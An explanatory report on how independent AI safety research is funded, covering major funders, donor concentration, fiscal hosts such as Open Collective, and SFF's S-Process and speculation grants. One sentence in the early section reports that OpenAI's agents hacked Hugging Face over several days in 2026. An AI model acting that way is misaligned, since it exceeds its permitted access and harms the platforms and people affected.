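# Funding Independent AI Safety Research: Open Collective, Speculation Grants and Regranting Compared with Endowed Foundations

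## Who pays for independent AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by making them follow human intent, detecting deception in them, or keeping them under human control as they grow more capable. AI companies, universities and government institutes all do some of it, and so do independent organisations, which are research groups outside all three. Independent organisations are usually nonprofits, funded mostly by gifts and grants.

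FAR.AI, which started in 2022, is one example. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI (2026) listed what the commitments it raised during 2025 would fund: growth from 15 researchers to more than 30, a new technical governance team, places for 20 or more fellows a year, and a third workshop each year. Most of that is salaries, stipends and events. The other large cost is compute, the processor time used to run experiments on AI models. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports that its staff encourage grantees to plan for bigger compute budgets and for higher pay to compete for the best people.

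Independent AI safety groups have little to sell. A safety technique does most good when every developer can use it, so researchers tend to publish it free, and the public benefits but has no particular reason to pay. AI companies could pay, but a group that inspects a company's models while depending on its fees has a conflict of interest. Philanthropy has instead funded groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of models that may be working against their users. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over several days in 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that philanthropy had built the capacity OpenAI used. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70m for Redwood over two years.

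### The terms of a grant

General support is money the recipient may spend on any part of its charitable work, while a restricted grant covers only a named project. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders in the field, reports that Coefficient Giving made a three-year general support grant of $25.6m in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund for restricted grants, the Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 winners from more than 800 applications, with £27m available in all. If a research idea fails, a group on general support can move its staff to a better one without the funder's permission, which a group on a restricted grant would need.

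Runway is the number of months a group can pay its costs from money already in hand. A group with $600,000 in the bank and costs of $50,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. A pledge doesn't extend the runway until the money arrives.

The remaining terms describe how donors hold their money. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that legally owns the money, while the donor recommends grants from it. For example, a donor might put in $1m of shares this year and recommend a $100,000 gift to a safety group three years later. An endowment is capital kept invested so that the returns can fund work indefinitely. An endowment of $100m with a payout rate (the share of its value spent each year) of 5% provides about $5m a year for as long as the investments keep their value. A spend-down funder plans to give away the capital itself. Spending the same $100m evenly over ten years provides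 at least $10m a year, after which the funding ends.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund compiled the figures below, which are as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is also a funder and includes itself in the list. It says many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | What it is | Moved in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
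| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409m | 232 | $1bn (own forecast) | Mainly through specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250m (estimate) | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | No figure | $200m (target) | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | No figure | $100m (upper limit of plan) | No |
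| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with UK and Swedish entities | No figure | No figure | $100m (plan) | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds for very wealthy donors | $35m | 88 | $64m (main round only) | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors share evaluators and split costs | $0 | 0 | $45m (forecast, first round) | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m (estimate) | No figure | $40m (private information) | No |
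| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | 27 | $20m (estimate) | No, 2026 calls closed |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | Under $10,000 | 17 | $11m (extrapolated) | Yes |
| Manifund | Public platform for project proposals | $6m | 144 projects | $8m (extrapolated) | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m (as predecessor) | 20 | $4m (estimate) | Yes |

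Some of these numbers are uncertain. Longview's $200m comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Astralis's $100m comes from a job advertisement. A separate Manifund database lists AISTOF's 2026 giving as $25m, not $40m. Some money also appears twice, since one funder in the table may give to another.

Coefficient Giving's row matters most, and it roughly agrees with the funder's own figures. Coefficient puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. Manifund reached its higher 2025 figure by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, which do not cover quite the same work. Research groups will not receive $1bn from Coefficient in 2026, because that figure counts commitments and several of the largest are spread over more than one year. The $70m for Redwood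 covers two years, and a $68m renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, covers three.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much harder to confirm. The Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) does list the recipients of a separate $50m in unrestricted grants, but these 163 US nonprofits are community services, arts bodies and local newsrooms, not safety researchers.

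Taken at face value, the 2025 column totals about $566m, of which Coefficient supplied 72%. Coefficient's share falls to 54% of roughly $1.84bn in the 2026 forecasts, mostly because of other funders whose figures are targets or estimates.

For a small group without connections, the last column may matter more than the totals, because the group has to wait for a grantmaker to find it unless a funder takes applications. Five funders take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $132m in 2026, or 7% of the total. Coefficient also takes applications for particular kinds of work, and funders that normally choose their own grantees sometimes do too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic that closed in October, offered around $10m for work on how countries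 other than the US and China can make AI safer.

The channels also make grants of very different sizes. In 2025 the average grant was about $1.8m at Coefficient, $390,000 at SFF and $58,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, while Manifund averaged $41,000 per project. Part of Manifund's money moves through regrantors, people who make grants from budgets that others supply; Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 of them. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that small grants matter because the established organisations that now receive large grants needed small early ones to get started.

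### The same donors behind several names

Much of the money that moves through these twelve channels comes from two fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient has been trying to attract other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200m from them that year, at least double the previous level. Total giving was a little over $1bn, so roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures. These figures also cover global health and animal welfare, so the proportion within AI safety could be different.

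Coefficient funds other organisations that make grants under their own names. One is BlueDot, which receives general support from Coefficient. Another is FAR.AI, which has a grant programme for academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking*, the programme's budget comes from a $12m grant from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then known.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other recurring donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Tallinn as the sole funder of that year's round. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20–40m across all its rounds, again with Tallinn's money. After Moskovitz joined, the main round alone came to $63.13m, with $34.10m from Tallinn and $29.03m from Moskovitz, according to Manifund. SFF had recommended $34.33m in 2025, so Tallinn's contribution hardly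 changed, and all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who already backed the field's largest funder.

Both donors also support Lightcone Commons. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed $10m from Tallinn, on condition that others contribute $10m, and about $5m from Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close, contributed about $2m and also seeded the Transformative AI Fund with roughly $0.9m. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round.

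The people who judge applications overlap as well. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and also evaluate for Lightcone Commons, as does the head of the Transformative AI Fund. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

Suppose a group needs $1m a year and raises $500,000 from Coefficient, $300,000 from SFF and $200,000 from Lightcone Commons. No funder supplies more than half. If the SFF and Lightcone grants are divided according to donors' shares of SFF's 2026 main round and Lightcone's launch list, Good Ventures and Moskovitz account for between $580,000 and $680,000 of the budget, depending on whether Good Ventures covered all of the Coefficient grant or four-fifths of it. Tallinn accounts for about $240,000 more, so two sources of wealth pay for at least 82% of the budget. If Moskovitz lost interest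 in the group's subject, all three grants would be at risk in the same year.

Applying to several channels is still useful, because a group that fails to convince one evaluator may persuade another. SFF used twelve evaluators on three separate tracks in 2025. Having several channels protects a group fairly well against one grantmaker's bad judgement, but much less well against a change in a donor's fortune or priorities. FAR.AI presents its diversified funding as a source of resilience, and its list of principal supporters for 2025 is broader than most groups could hope for: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research centre at Georgetown University) and a fund that AI companies support through their industry body. A year later, however, two of these five had funding from Moskovitz.

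The donors may also share a source of wealth. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), he asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Potential new money is also tied to AI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, whose value depends on the company's share price. Stan goes as far as calling independent scrutiny of frontier AI a derivative of the valuations of the companies under scrutiny.

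Some donors are outside this circle. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen people, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years to a new fund that takes applications at any time. These sums are small compared with Coefficient's, but a group that wants a separate source of income would do better to seek money from these donors than to add another channel funded by Moskovitz or Tallinn.

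### Work that outlasts its grant

Most of the grants described so far run for six months to three years. That suits much safety research, because an experimental group can set deadlines for its goals. FAR.AI, for example, aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. Short grants are a poor fit for long-horizon research, which needs five years or more before outsiders can judge its results. An example is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of how learning systems come to have goals. A researcher on such a problem may have to ask for a renewal two or three times before finishing anything.

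Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and praised people whose attempts at hard problems had not worked out. Not all commenters agreed that ambition deserves more money. One, posting as Buck, was glad that the Alignment Research Center had done its theoretical work, but thought that mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more valuable work instead.

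Both may be right, which makes the funder's decision difficult. After two years, a project that needs ten and a project that will never succeed can look much the same. The question is which source of money suits work that cannot show results within a grant period, and how a funder can support such work for long enough without paying indefinitely for failure.

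## Open Collective and fiscal hosts

Two researchers without a registered organisation usually can't accept a $300,000 grant from a foundation. Many groups in this position use a fiscal host, a registered entity that receives, holds and pays out money for groups that lack their own legal or charitable status. Open Collective is a website where hosts and groups can manage this money in public. It makes no research grants of its own. A group's choice of host affects how much of a grant reaches the researchers and how safe the money is while the host holds it.

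### The platform, the hosts and the collectives

Strictly speaking, Open Collective is a software platform for raising, managing and paying out money, with a public record of the transactions. According to Open Collective, a US company called OFi Technologies operates the software, and a nonprofit called OFi Consortium owns all of that company.

Fiscal hosts are separate organisations that use the software. Open Collective describes them as incorporated bodies, typically nonprofits, that let a project use their legal entity and bank account instead of its own. Each host decides which groups to accept and what to charge them. Americans usually call the arrangement fiscal sponsorship.

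A collective is a group that a host has accepted. It may have no legal existence. Its balance on the website shows how much money in the host's own bank account the host is holding for the group.

Several organisations have confusingly similar names. Open Source Collective is a fiscal host for open-source software projects. Open Collective Foundation was a fiscal host for American charitable groups until it closed in 2024. Open Collective Inc. built the platform but no longer runs it. Hosts don't have to use the platform. Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety projects, instead gives project leaders its own portal for checking their balances.

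### The route of one donation

Suppose a supporter gives $1,000 by card to a safety group whose host charges 10%. The money goes to the host's account, and the payment processor deducts a fee. The PHP programming-language project, whose host is Open Source Collective, puts this fee at 1–5%, depending on the payment method. At 3%, it is $30. The host then takes its $100. Open Collective's *Old OC Docs* explain that the ledger records the contribution as a credit, then each fee as a separate debit. The group is left with a balance of $870, which anybody can look up.

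The platform may also ask the donor for a voluntary tip on top of the gift. Open Collective's *Platform Subscription* lets organisations choose a 5% fee on crowdfunding contributions instead of tips.

Large grants often come by bank transfer or cheque. The host's staff enter these by hand as "added funds" and can date the entry to the day the money arrived. The public record of a large grant therefore depends on them entering it correctly and on time.

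To spend the money, somebody has to file an expense claim, such as a contractor's invoice for $500. Open Collective's *Become a Fiscal Host* describes two approvals. An administrator of the collective first checks that the expense serves the project, and an administrator at the host then checks the paperwork, such as receipts, and looks for anything suspicious. The host can refuse to pay for something the researchers have chosen to buy. If both administrators approve, the host pays the contractor and the group's balance falls to $370.

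### What hosts charge

Each host on Open Collective sets its own fee, and the default, according to Open Collective's *Setting your Fiscal Host Fees*, is a percentage of incoming funds. Fees elsewhere depend partly on the legal arrangement. Under what US lawyers call Model A, the project becomes part of the host. Under Model C, the project keeps a separate identity, and the host receives gifts earmarked for it and passes them on as grants. Fees are usually lower under Model C because the host does less work.

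Two hosts look specifically for AI safety work. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe a good candidate as a researcher with a grant or a new five-person organisation. Convergence Analysis asks for annual spending of at least $100,000 and a start within six months, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. For comparison, the table below also includes Educopia (*Fiscal Sponsorship*) and Social Good Fund (*Sponsorship Admin Cost*), which have wider remits, and Open Source Collective, whose fee comes from Irving (2021), *Our fees aren't changing, but how we show them is*.

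| Host | Fee | Cost if a group receives $500,000 in a year and uses it all |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $25,000–50,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $33,000 |
| Social Good Fund | 8% for Model A, 6.5% for US Model C, falling above $500,000 | $40,000 or $32,500 |
| Open Source Collective | 10% of contributions | $50,000, plus payment processing |
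| Educopia | 15% for Model A, 10% for Model C (projects joining after June 2026) | $75,000 or $50,000 |

Whether a host charges its fee on revenue or on spending matters more for long grants. If a funder pays five years of support in advance, a host that charges on revenue can take its whole fee at the start, while a host that charges on spending collects it as the group spends the money. If the group left the host that charged on revenue after two years, it would have paid for three years of services it would never use, unless the contract provided for a refund.

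A fiscal host's tax status also affects which projects it suits. Ashgro is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US category for charities. Open Source Collective is a 501(c)(6), a category for business and trade associations, and warns donors that they can't deduct gifts to its projects as charitable contributions. It could suit a safety group's software library that companies sponsor, but be a poor choice for a group that depends on charitable foundations.

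Until 2026, the platform took 15% of the fees that hosts charged their groups. Hodierne (2026), in *Updated pricing for Organizations, designed for long-term sustainability*, replaced this with flat monthly plans for hosts, which start at $0, $60 and $320 depending on features and rise with the number of active collectives and expenses. A host that receives $2m a year for its groups and charges them 10% earns $200,000 in fees, of which the platform used to take $30,000. That host would now pay from $3,840 a year for the top plan, and more if it has many active collectives and expenses. Collectives pay no platform fee under the new terms, but some hosts that charged their groups nothing, and so paid the platform nothing, now have to pay.

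### Atlas Computing's public ledger

Atlas Computing is a small AI safety group that raises money through Open Collective. Its fiscal host is Metagov, a nonprofit that studies digital governance. Evan Miyazono, who leads Atlas, began by promoting "provable safety properties", mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave in a limited domain. On 23 April 2026, Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page showed $2,070,077 raised, $1,902,970 spent and $167,107 left.

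The page offers two crowdfunding tiers, "backer" for $5 a month and "sponsor" for $100 a month, but on that date nobody had signed up for either. Nearly all the money had come from organisations.

| Donors on the page | Given | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised funds and charities that run them (Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable, Daffy Charitable Fund) | $1,345,000 | 65.0% |
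| Six other organisations, including Schmidt Sciences ($300,000), Protocol Labs ($250,000) and Amazon ($75,000) | $694,450 | 33.5% |
| Two named individuals | $16,316 | 0.8% |
| Contributions outside the list of top donors | $14,311 | 0.7% |

Institutions were therefore the legal donors of at least 98.5% of the total. One or more wealthy people could be behind the donor-advised funds, but the ledger doesn't identify them. Open Collective documents a contractor's invoice thoroughly but discloses much less about the origin of an $805,000 gift.

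The earliest gifts listed date from April 2024, so Atlas spent $1,902,970 over roughly 24 months, or about $79,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining $167,107 would last about two months. This estimate is rough because costs may have fallen since the early months, and Atlas could have money or signed pledges elsewhere. The page also gives an "estimated annual budget" of $422,537, less than half the average yearly spending. If Atlas had cut its costs to that level, the balance would last nearly five months.

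The page doesn't list Metagov's fee. A fee of 5% of everything raised would be about $104,000 over the two years. A 10% fee would be $207,000, which is more than Atlas had left.

In *Atlas Computing updates*, an email to supporters, Miyazono (2024) said that readers could give through Open Collective but asked anybody interested in larger contributions to get in touch directly. So the page was never the main way of finding donors. Miyazono also reported $15,000 from Banyan Collective, close to the $16,000 in the ledger, and $800,000 "in-flight" in speculation grants from SFF, which are fast grants that one person with a budget can approve. SFF isn't among the donors listed on the page, but it recommends grants for donors to pay, so the money could have arrived under another name. It could also have gone to a different account or never come, and the ledger doesn't show which happened.

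Later emails describe plans that the balance could hardly support. In the *Atlas Computing updates* of November 2025, Miyazono hoped that a small cohort of new staff would start in December or January. By the February 2026 updates, Miyazono hoped they would start later that quarter, Atlas was "deep in recruiting and fundraising", and Miyazono was asking readers about open calls for funding. No email includes a balance or a reason for the delay, so a shortage of money is only one possible explanation. But the ledger balance that April would have paid two people $80,000 each for a year, leaving almost nothing for events or contractors.

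The emails also record a change of direction that the ledger could not show. By early 2026 Atlas wanted to identify neglected problems in AI resilience and build new organisations to solve them. Anybody judging whether Atlas used its $1.9m well would need to know this. A donor who read only the emails, however, would not have learned how little money was left.

### What a host spares a group

Under Model A, the host does most of a small charity's office work, including signing contracts, running payroll, keeping the accounts and filing tax returns. Ashgro's staff argue that setting up a charity is often not worthwhile for a small or temporary project because it is complex, expensive and slow. A group can instead join a host that already has charitable status and start work when its grant arrives.

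That status gives a project access to more funders, because donor-advised funds and private foundations often require their grants to go to a public charity. US law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations, largely according to how broad their financial support is. A new group that relies on one or two large grants can find it hard to keep public charity status.

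The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* sets out the public support test, which covers five years of income. To pass the version for charities funded mainly by gifts, a charity must get at least a third of its support from the general public. A charity that falls short can still pass a looser "facts and circumstances" test. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* (2025) explains that the looser test requires at least a tenth of the charity's support to be public, along with evidence that it continues to attract public support.

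Public Counsel explains that a gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If a safety group raises $500,000 over five years from 100 people who give $5,000 each, the cap is $10,000, so all the money counts and the group's public support is 100%. If a private foundation then adds $4.5m, total support rises to $5m and the cap to $100,000. The group can count $600,000 as public support, which is 12% of the total. If the foundation gave $9.5m instead, public support would be 7% and the group would fail both tests.

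If *S* is the total of small gifts and *L* is one large gift, the public share is *S*/(*S* + *L*) plus 2%. The share stays above one third only if *L* is less than about 2.2 times *S*. A second large donor adds only another two percentage points to the share. Much of the field's money comes from two fortunes, so a young charity could easily run into this limit.

The 2% cap generally does not apply to grants from governments and publicly supported charities. A donation made through a donor-advised fund at a public charity may therefore reduce the group's public support percentage less than the same amount given through a private foundation.

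A Model A host removes the problem for the group, because the group is no longer a separate charity and has no test of its own to pass. The host has to pass instead, based on the combined income of all its projects. That is easier for a host whose projects have many different donors. A host that served only AI safety groups and got most of its income from the same two private foundations would still have to monitor whether it was passing.

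### How common hosting is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes grant data that give some idea of how many AI safety groups use hosts. For each of the 88 recommendations in its 2025 round, SFF lists the organisation it wants to support and the body that will receive the money. The two differ in 34 recommendations, not counting university labs and the in-house programmes of larger institutes. Those 34 total about $11.9m, or 35% of the $34.33m that SFF recommended.

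| Receiving body | Recommendations | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 8, one of them shared | $1.6m |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 4 | $1.2m |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 3 | $1.2m |
| Epistea | 3 | $0.9m |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | $0.5m |
| The Hack Foundation | 2 | $1.8m |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 | $0.9m |
| Nine others | 1 each | $3.5m |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Half of the one shared with Ashgro | $0.3m |

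The list doesn't give each group's legal arrangement, so the true number of hosted groups could be a little lower. SecureBio, for instance, was to receive $1.5m for SecureDNA, and the two may be closer than an ordinary host and project. Some of the money was also conditional on the group raising matching funds. On any reasonable count, well over a quarter of the recommendations went through a host. Metagov, which hosts Atlas on Open Collective, isn't among the recipients, so a search of Metagov there would have turned up none of these grants.

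Fiscal hosts receive grants for large projects as well as for individual researchers. The second-largest recommendation in the round was $1.635m for the AI Policy Institute, through the Hack Foundation. Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, was to receive $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell. Running a charity with its own board and accounts would be a large overhead for one or two people working on theory. Manifund also hosts some projects, so SFF's list covers only some of the projects that use a host.

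### What a group gives up

Losing legal control can matter more to a project than the host's fee. Under Model A, according to Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), the host has complete control over the project and full legal liability for it, and the staff become the host's employees. The host also owns the intellectual property that the project creates, unless a written agreement says otherwise. For a group that has spent eight years on a theory or a body of code, this ownership could determine whether the group can take its work to another institution.

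Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some hosts keep significant oversight of a project's activities and restrict how it uses money, while others allow more autonomy. Two hosts with the same 8% fee can therefore be very different to work with. A group can learn more from a host's contract, and from other projects that have worked with it, than from its fee.

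Charity law also limits what a hosted group can do. Ashgro's projects can do non-partisan policy research, but they can't support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation. These limits will rarely affect a technical group, but a group that moves from studying AI risks to campaigning for a particular bill may need to run that work through another legal entity. An independent 501(c)(3) would face similar restrictions, so they come from charitable status more than from hosting. But a hosted group shares its host's tax status with unrelated groups, so the host has reason to be cautious on behalf of all of them.

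### The closure of Open Collective Foundation

A hosted group also depends on its host staying open. Open Collective Foundation was one of the largest hosts on the platform, with more than 600 collectives. Its staff told the collectives in an email dated 27 February 2024 that the board had decided to dissolve the foundation, according to the forwarded copy in Strode (2024), *Important update*.

The email from Open Collective Foundation (2024) gave 15 March, 17 days after the email, as the last day for donations. Collectives could have employees until 30 June and could spend or transfer their money until 30 September. The foundation would dissolve on 31 December. Each collective could spend its balance and close, move to another host, or transfer its money to another charity.

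Collectives would have faced different deadlines depending on their circumstances. A collective with a year's budget saved and no staff had seven months to arrange a move. One expecting a grant instalment in April had to find another host before it could accept the money. A collective with employees had four months to find them a new employer or lose them. For a research group, this last problem is the most serious, because the knowledge in a long project is largely in the heads of the people doing it.

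The board's reasons were financial. In the public notice, *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Strode (2024) wrote that the foundation had tripled in size during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems to support that growth. The foundation also told collectives by email that it could not sustain its business model with so many complex services and the fees it paid to Open Collective Inc. It had stopped taking new collectives in late 2023 to deal with its problems, then concluded that it could not afford the necessary changes.

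In the 2026 talk *The buyout*, Ben Nickolls of Open Source Collective and a colleague explained that groups had originally paid 5% to the platform and 5% to their host. When the two charges became a single host fee, the two largest hosts kept paying half of it to the platform, rather than the 15% due under the ordinary terms. On a $1,000 gift with a 10% fee, a large host kept $50 for accounting, payroll and compliance, while a smaller host on ordinary terms would have kept $85. The two large hosts together paid the platform about $1.2m in 2023. The fees can't fully explain the foundation's closure, because Open Source Collective had the same arrangement and survived. But the foundation did more complicated work, including employing people, on the same half share.

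The foundation stopped hosting collectives on schedule. In October 2024, its board members Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* that many collectives had found new hosts or formed their own charities, and many others had stopped operating. They gave no numbers for either group. Other hosts had offered to take stranded collectives. Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosting Options* included an offer from Huddlecraft, a British organisation that charged a 4.25% fee and £50 for set-up, but was looking for projects based in the UK or working in pounds.

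An orderly closure like this protects the money better than the work. The foundation recognised a duty to safeguard each collective's charitable assets, and it gave them months to move. But it couldn't guarantee that another host would accept them on good terms before their staff took other jobs. The same risk applies to the SFF recommendations above. If Ashgro closed, eight AI safety projects on that list would have to look for a new host at the same time. A group can reduce the risk by finding out in advance which other hosts would take it, and by getting a contract that lets it leave with its money, data and intellectual property.

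### A new owner for the platform

The foundation's closure cost the platform about half its income, though the website stayed up, according to Nickolls and his colleague. They feared that Open Collective Inc., which had investors to satisfy, would replace the lost revenue by moving into a business that did not serve its existing users. Gardner (2024) writes in *Open Source Collective welcomes OFiCo* that Open Source Collective began working on an alternative in April 2024. On 1 October the platform's team moved to OFi Consortium, a nonprofit that a group of hosts had created.

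The hosts couldn't afford to buy the platform, so its chief executive, Pia Mancini, gave the consortium all of her shares and options in the company. The company then bought them back in exchange for the assets needed to run the platform and some start-up money. Open Collective said in the announcement that the company would keep the brand and most of its cash reserves.

The hosts that use the platform now govern it, which makes a repeat of the old fee dispute less likely. The consortium and its operating company had a combined budget of around $1m in 2025, and the platform still relies heavily on Open Source Collective for income. Nickolls's colleague acknowledged that losing that host would be devastating, and the team is trying to recruit more large hosts. For a safety group, the failure of the platform would be less serious than the failure of the group's own host. The group would lose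 its donation page and public ledger, but its money would still be in the host's bank account.

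## Speculation grants and the S-Process

A fiscal host can receive a grant on a group's behalf, but the group still has to find a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) decides most of its grants through the S-Process, in which several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer program uses their estimates to calculate grant amounts. A round takes about six to eight months. SFF offers faster speculation grants for groups that can't wait that long.

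### How the program divides the money

The "S" in S-Process stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders in each round agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders. They then work together in an app over several meetings until they settle the grant amounts.

Each evaluator draws a marginal value curve for each applicant, showing how much one more dollar is worth once the applicant has received a given amount. The curves can't rise, as a commenter who helps run the process explained under *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a blogger's assessment of the field's grantmakers. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it is worth to let each of them direct one more dollar. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has evaluated for SFF four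 times, summarizes the next step in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as everyone taking turns giving to the best opportunity they have left.

Suppose a funder has $400,000, two evaluators called Ana and Ben, and three applicants: a theory group, a lab that tests AI models, and a training programme. To keep the arithmetic simple, the money moves in blocks of $100,000. The table shows the value per dollar of each block.

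| Whose estimate, and of what | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder: money directed by Ana | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Funder: money directed by Ben | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ana: theory group | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ana: testing lab | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ana: training programme | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ben: theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: testing lab | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ben: training programme | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

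The funder's highest value is 1.0, so Ana directs the first block to the theory group. Ben directs the second (0.9) to the testing lab. Ben also directs the third, because the funder values a second block through Ben at 0.8 and a second through Ana at 0.7. Ben gives it to the training programme, which Ben values at 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a second block to the testing lab. Ana directs the last block to the theory group again. The theory group ends up with $200,000, and the other two with $100,000 each.

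The theory group gets half the money even though Ben thinks it is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' values, the theory group's first block would have scored 0.45. The testing lab's first two blocks would have scored 0.8 and 0.6, and the training programme's 0.7 and 0.5, so the lab and the programme would have received all four blocks.

The same curves show where money from a larger budget would go. A fifth block would go through Ben to the testing lab. SFF simulated larger budgets using its real data and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $15m, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have received $1.21m on top of its $548,000. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence isn't among the 88 published recommendations,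 but would have received $360,000 of the next $5m. An applicant that gets nothing may therefore have narrowly missed being funded.

### One enthusiastic evaluator

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) states that the S-Process generally favours, by design, projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that all of them like. Six of the 2025 evaluators worked in the main track, three in a track on fairness and three in a track on freedom. SFF also added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's.

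In 30 of the 88 recommendations, all the money came from one of the three tracks and none from the averaged evaluator. These projects did not need wide agreement to win a grant, though some may have had several supporters within their track. The freedom track accounted for $1.561m of the $1.607m recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. The company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, although at least two evaluators asked SFF to record publicly that they did not endorse it. By contrast, $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000 came from the averaged evaluator.

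In the S-Process, a sceptical evaluator can argue against a project in the meetings but can't vote it down. This suits unusual research, which often has a few strong supporters and many doubters, but it also means one person's mistake can be expensive.

The amount each track directs depends heavily on the funder's own curves. SFF had expected the freedom track to direct $2–4m and the main track $6–12m. The three freedom evaluators actually directed $13.99m, or about $4.7m each, while the six main-track evaluators directed $14.97m, or $2.5m each. The fairness track directed $1.8m in total. A group whose work appealed to the freedom evaluators could therefore receive far more money than one whose work appealed to the fairness evaluators. SFF also chooses new evaluators for each round, so a group seeking a renewal may find that its main supporter is no longer an evaluator. The funder makes the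 final decision, and in 2025 Jaan Tallinn could adjust the amounts at the end.

### Applying for a speculation grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes speculation grants on the advice of individuals it calls Speculators. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, lists about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20m, up from $4m at the start. A typical budget was $400,000, and the average was about $500,000. All the money at that time came from Jaan Tallinn. Speculators never hold the money, and each budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how much SFF plans to give on that person's advice.

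An applicant fills in one form, which serves as both a request for a speculation grant and an application to the next S-Process round. The form has to be completed in full even for a speculation grant, because the evaluators will need the full application later. Any Speculator can approve a grant alone, as soon as one week after the request, but SFF promises no deadline. Some Speculators wait until up to two weeks after applications close so that they can compare all the candidates.

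A speculation grant also guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application in the round. An evaluator can add an application that no Speculator has backed, but this seems to be rare. Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, 82 show a speculation grant.

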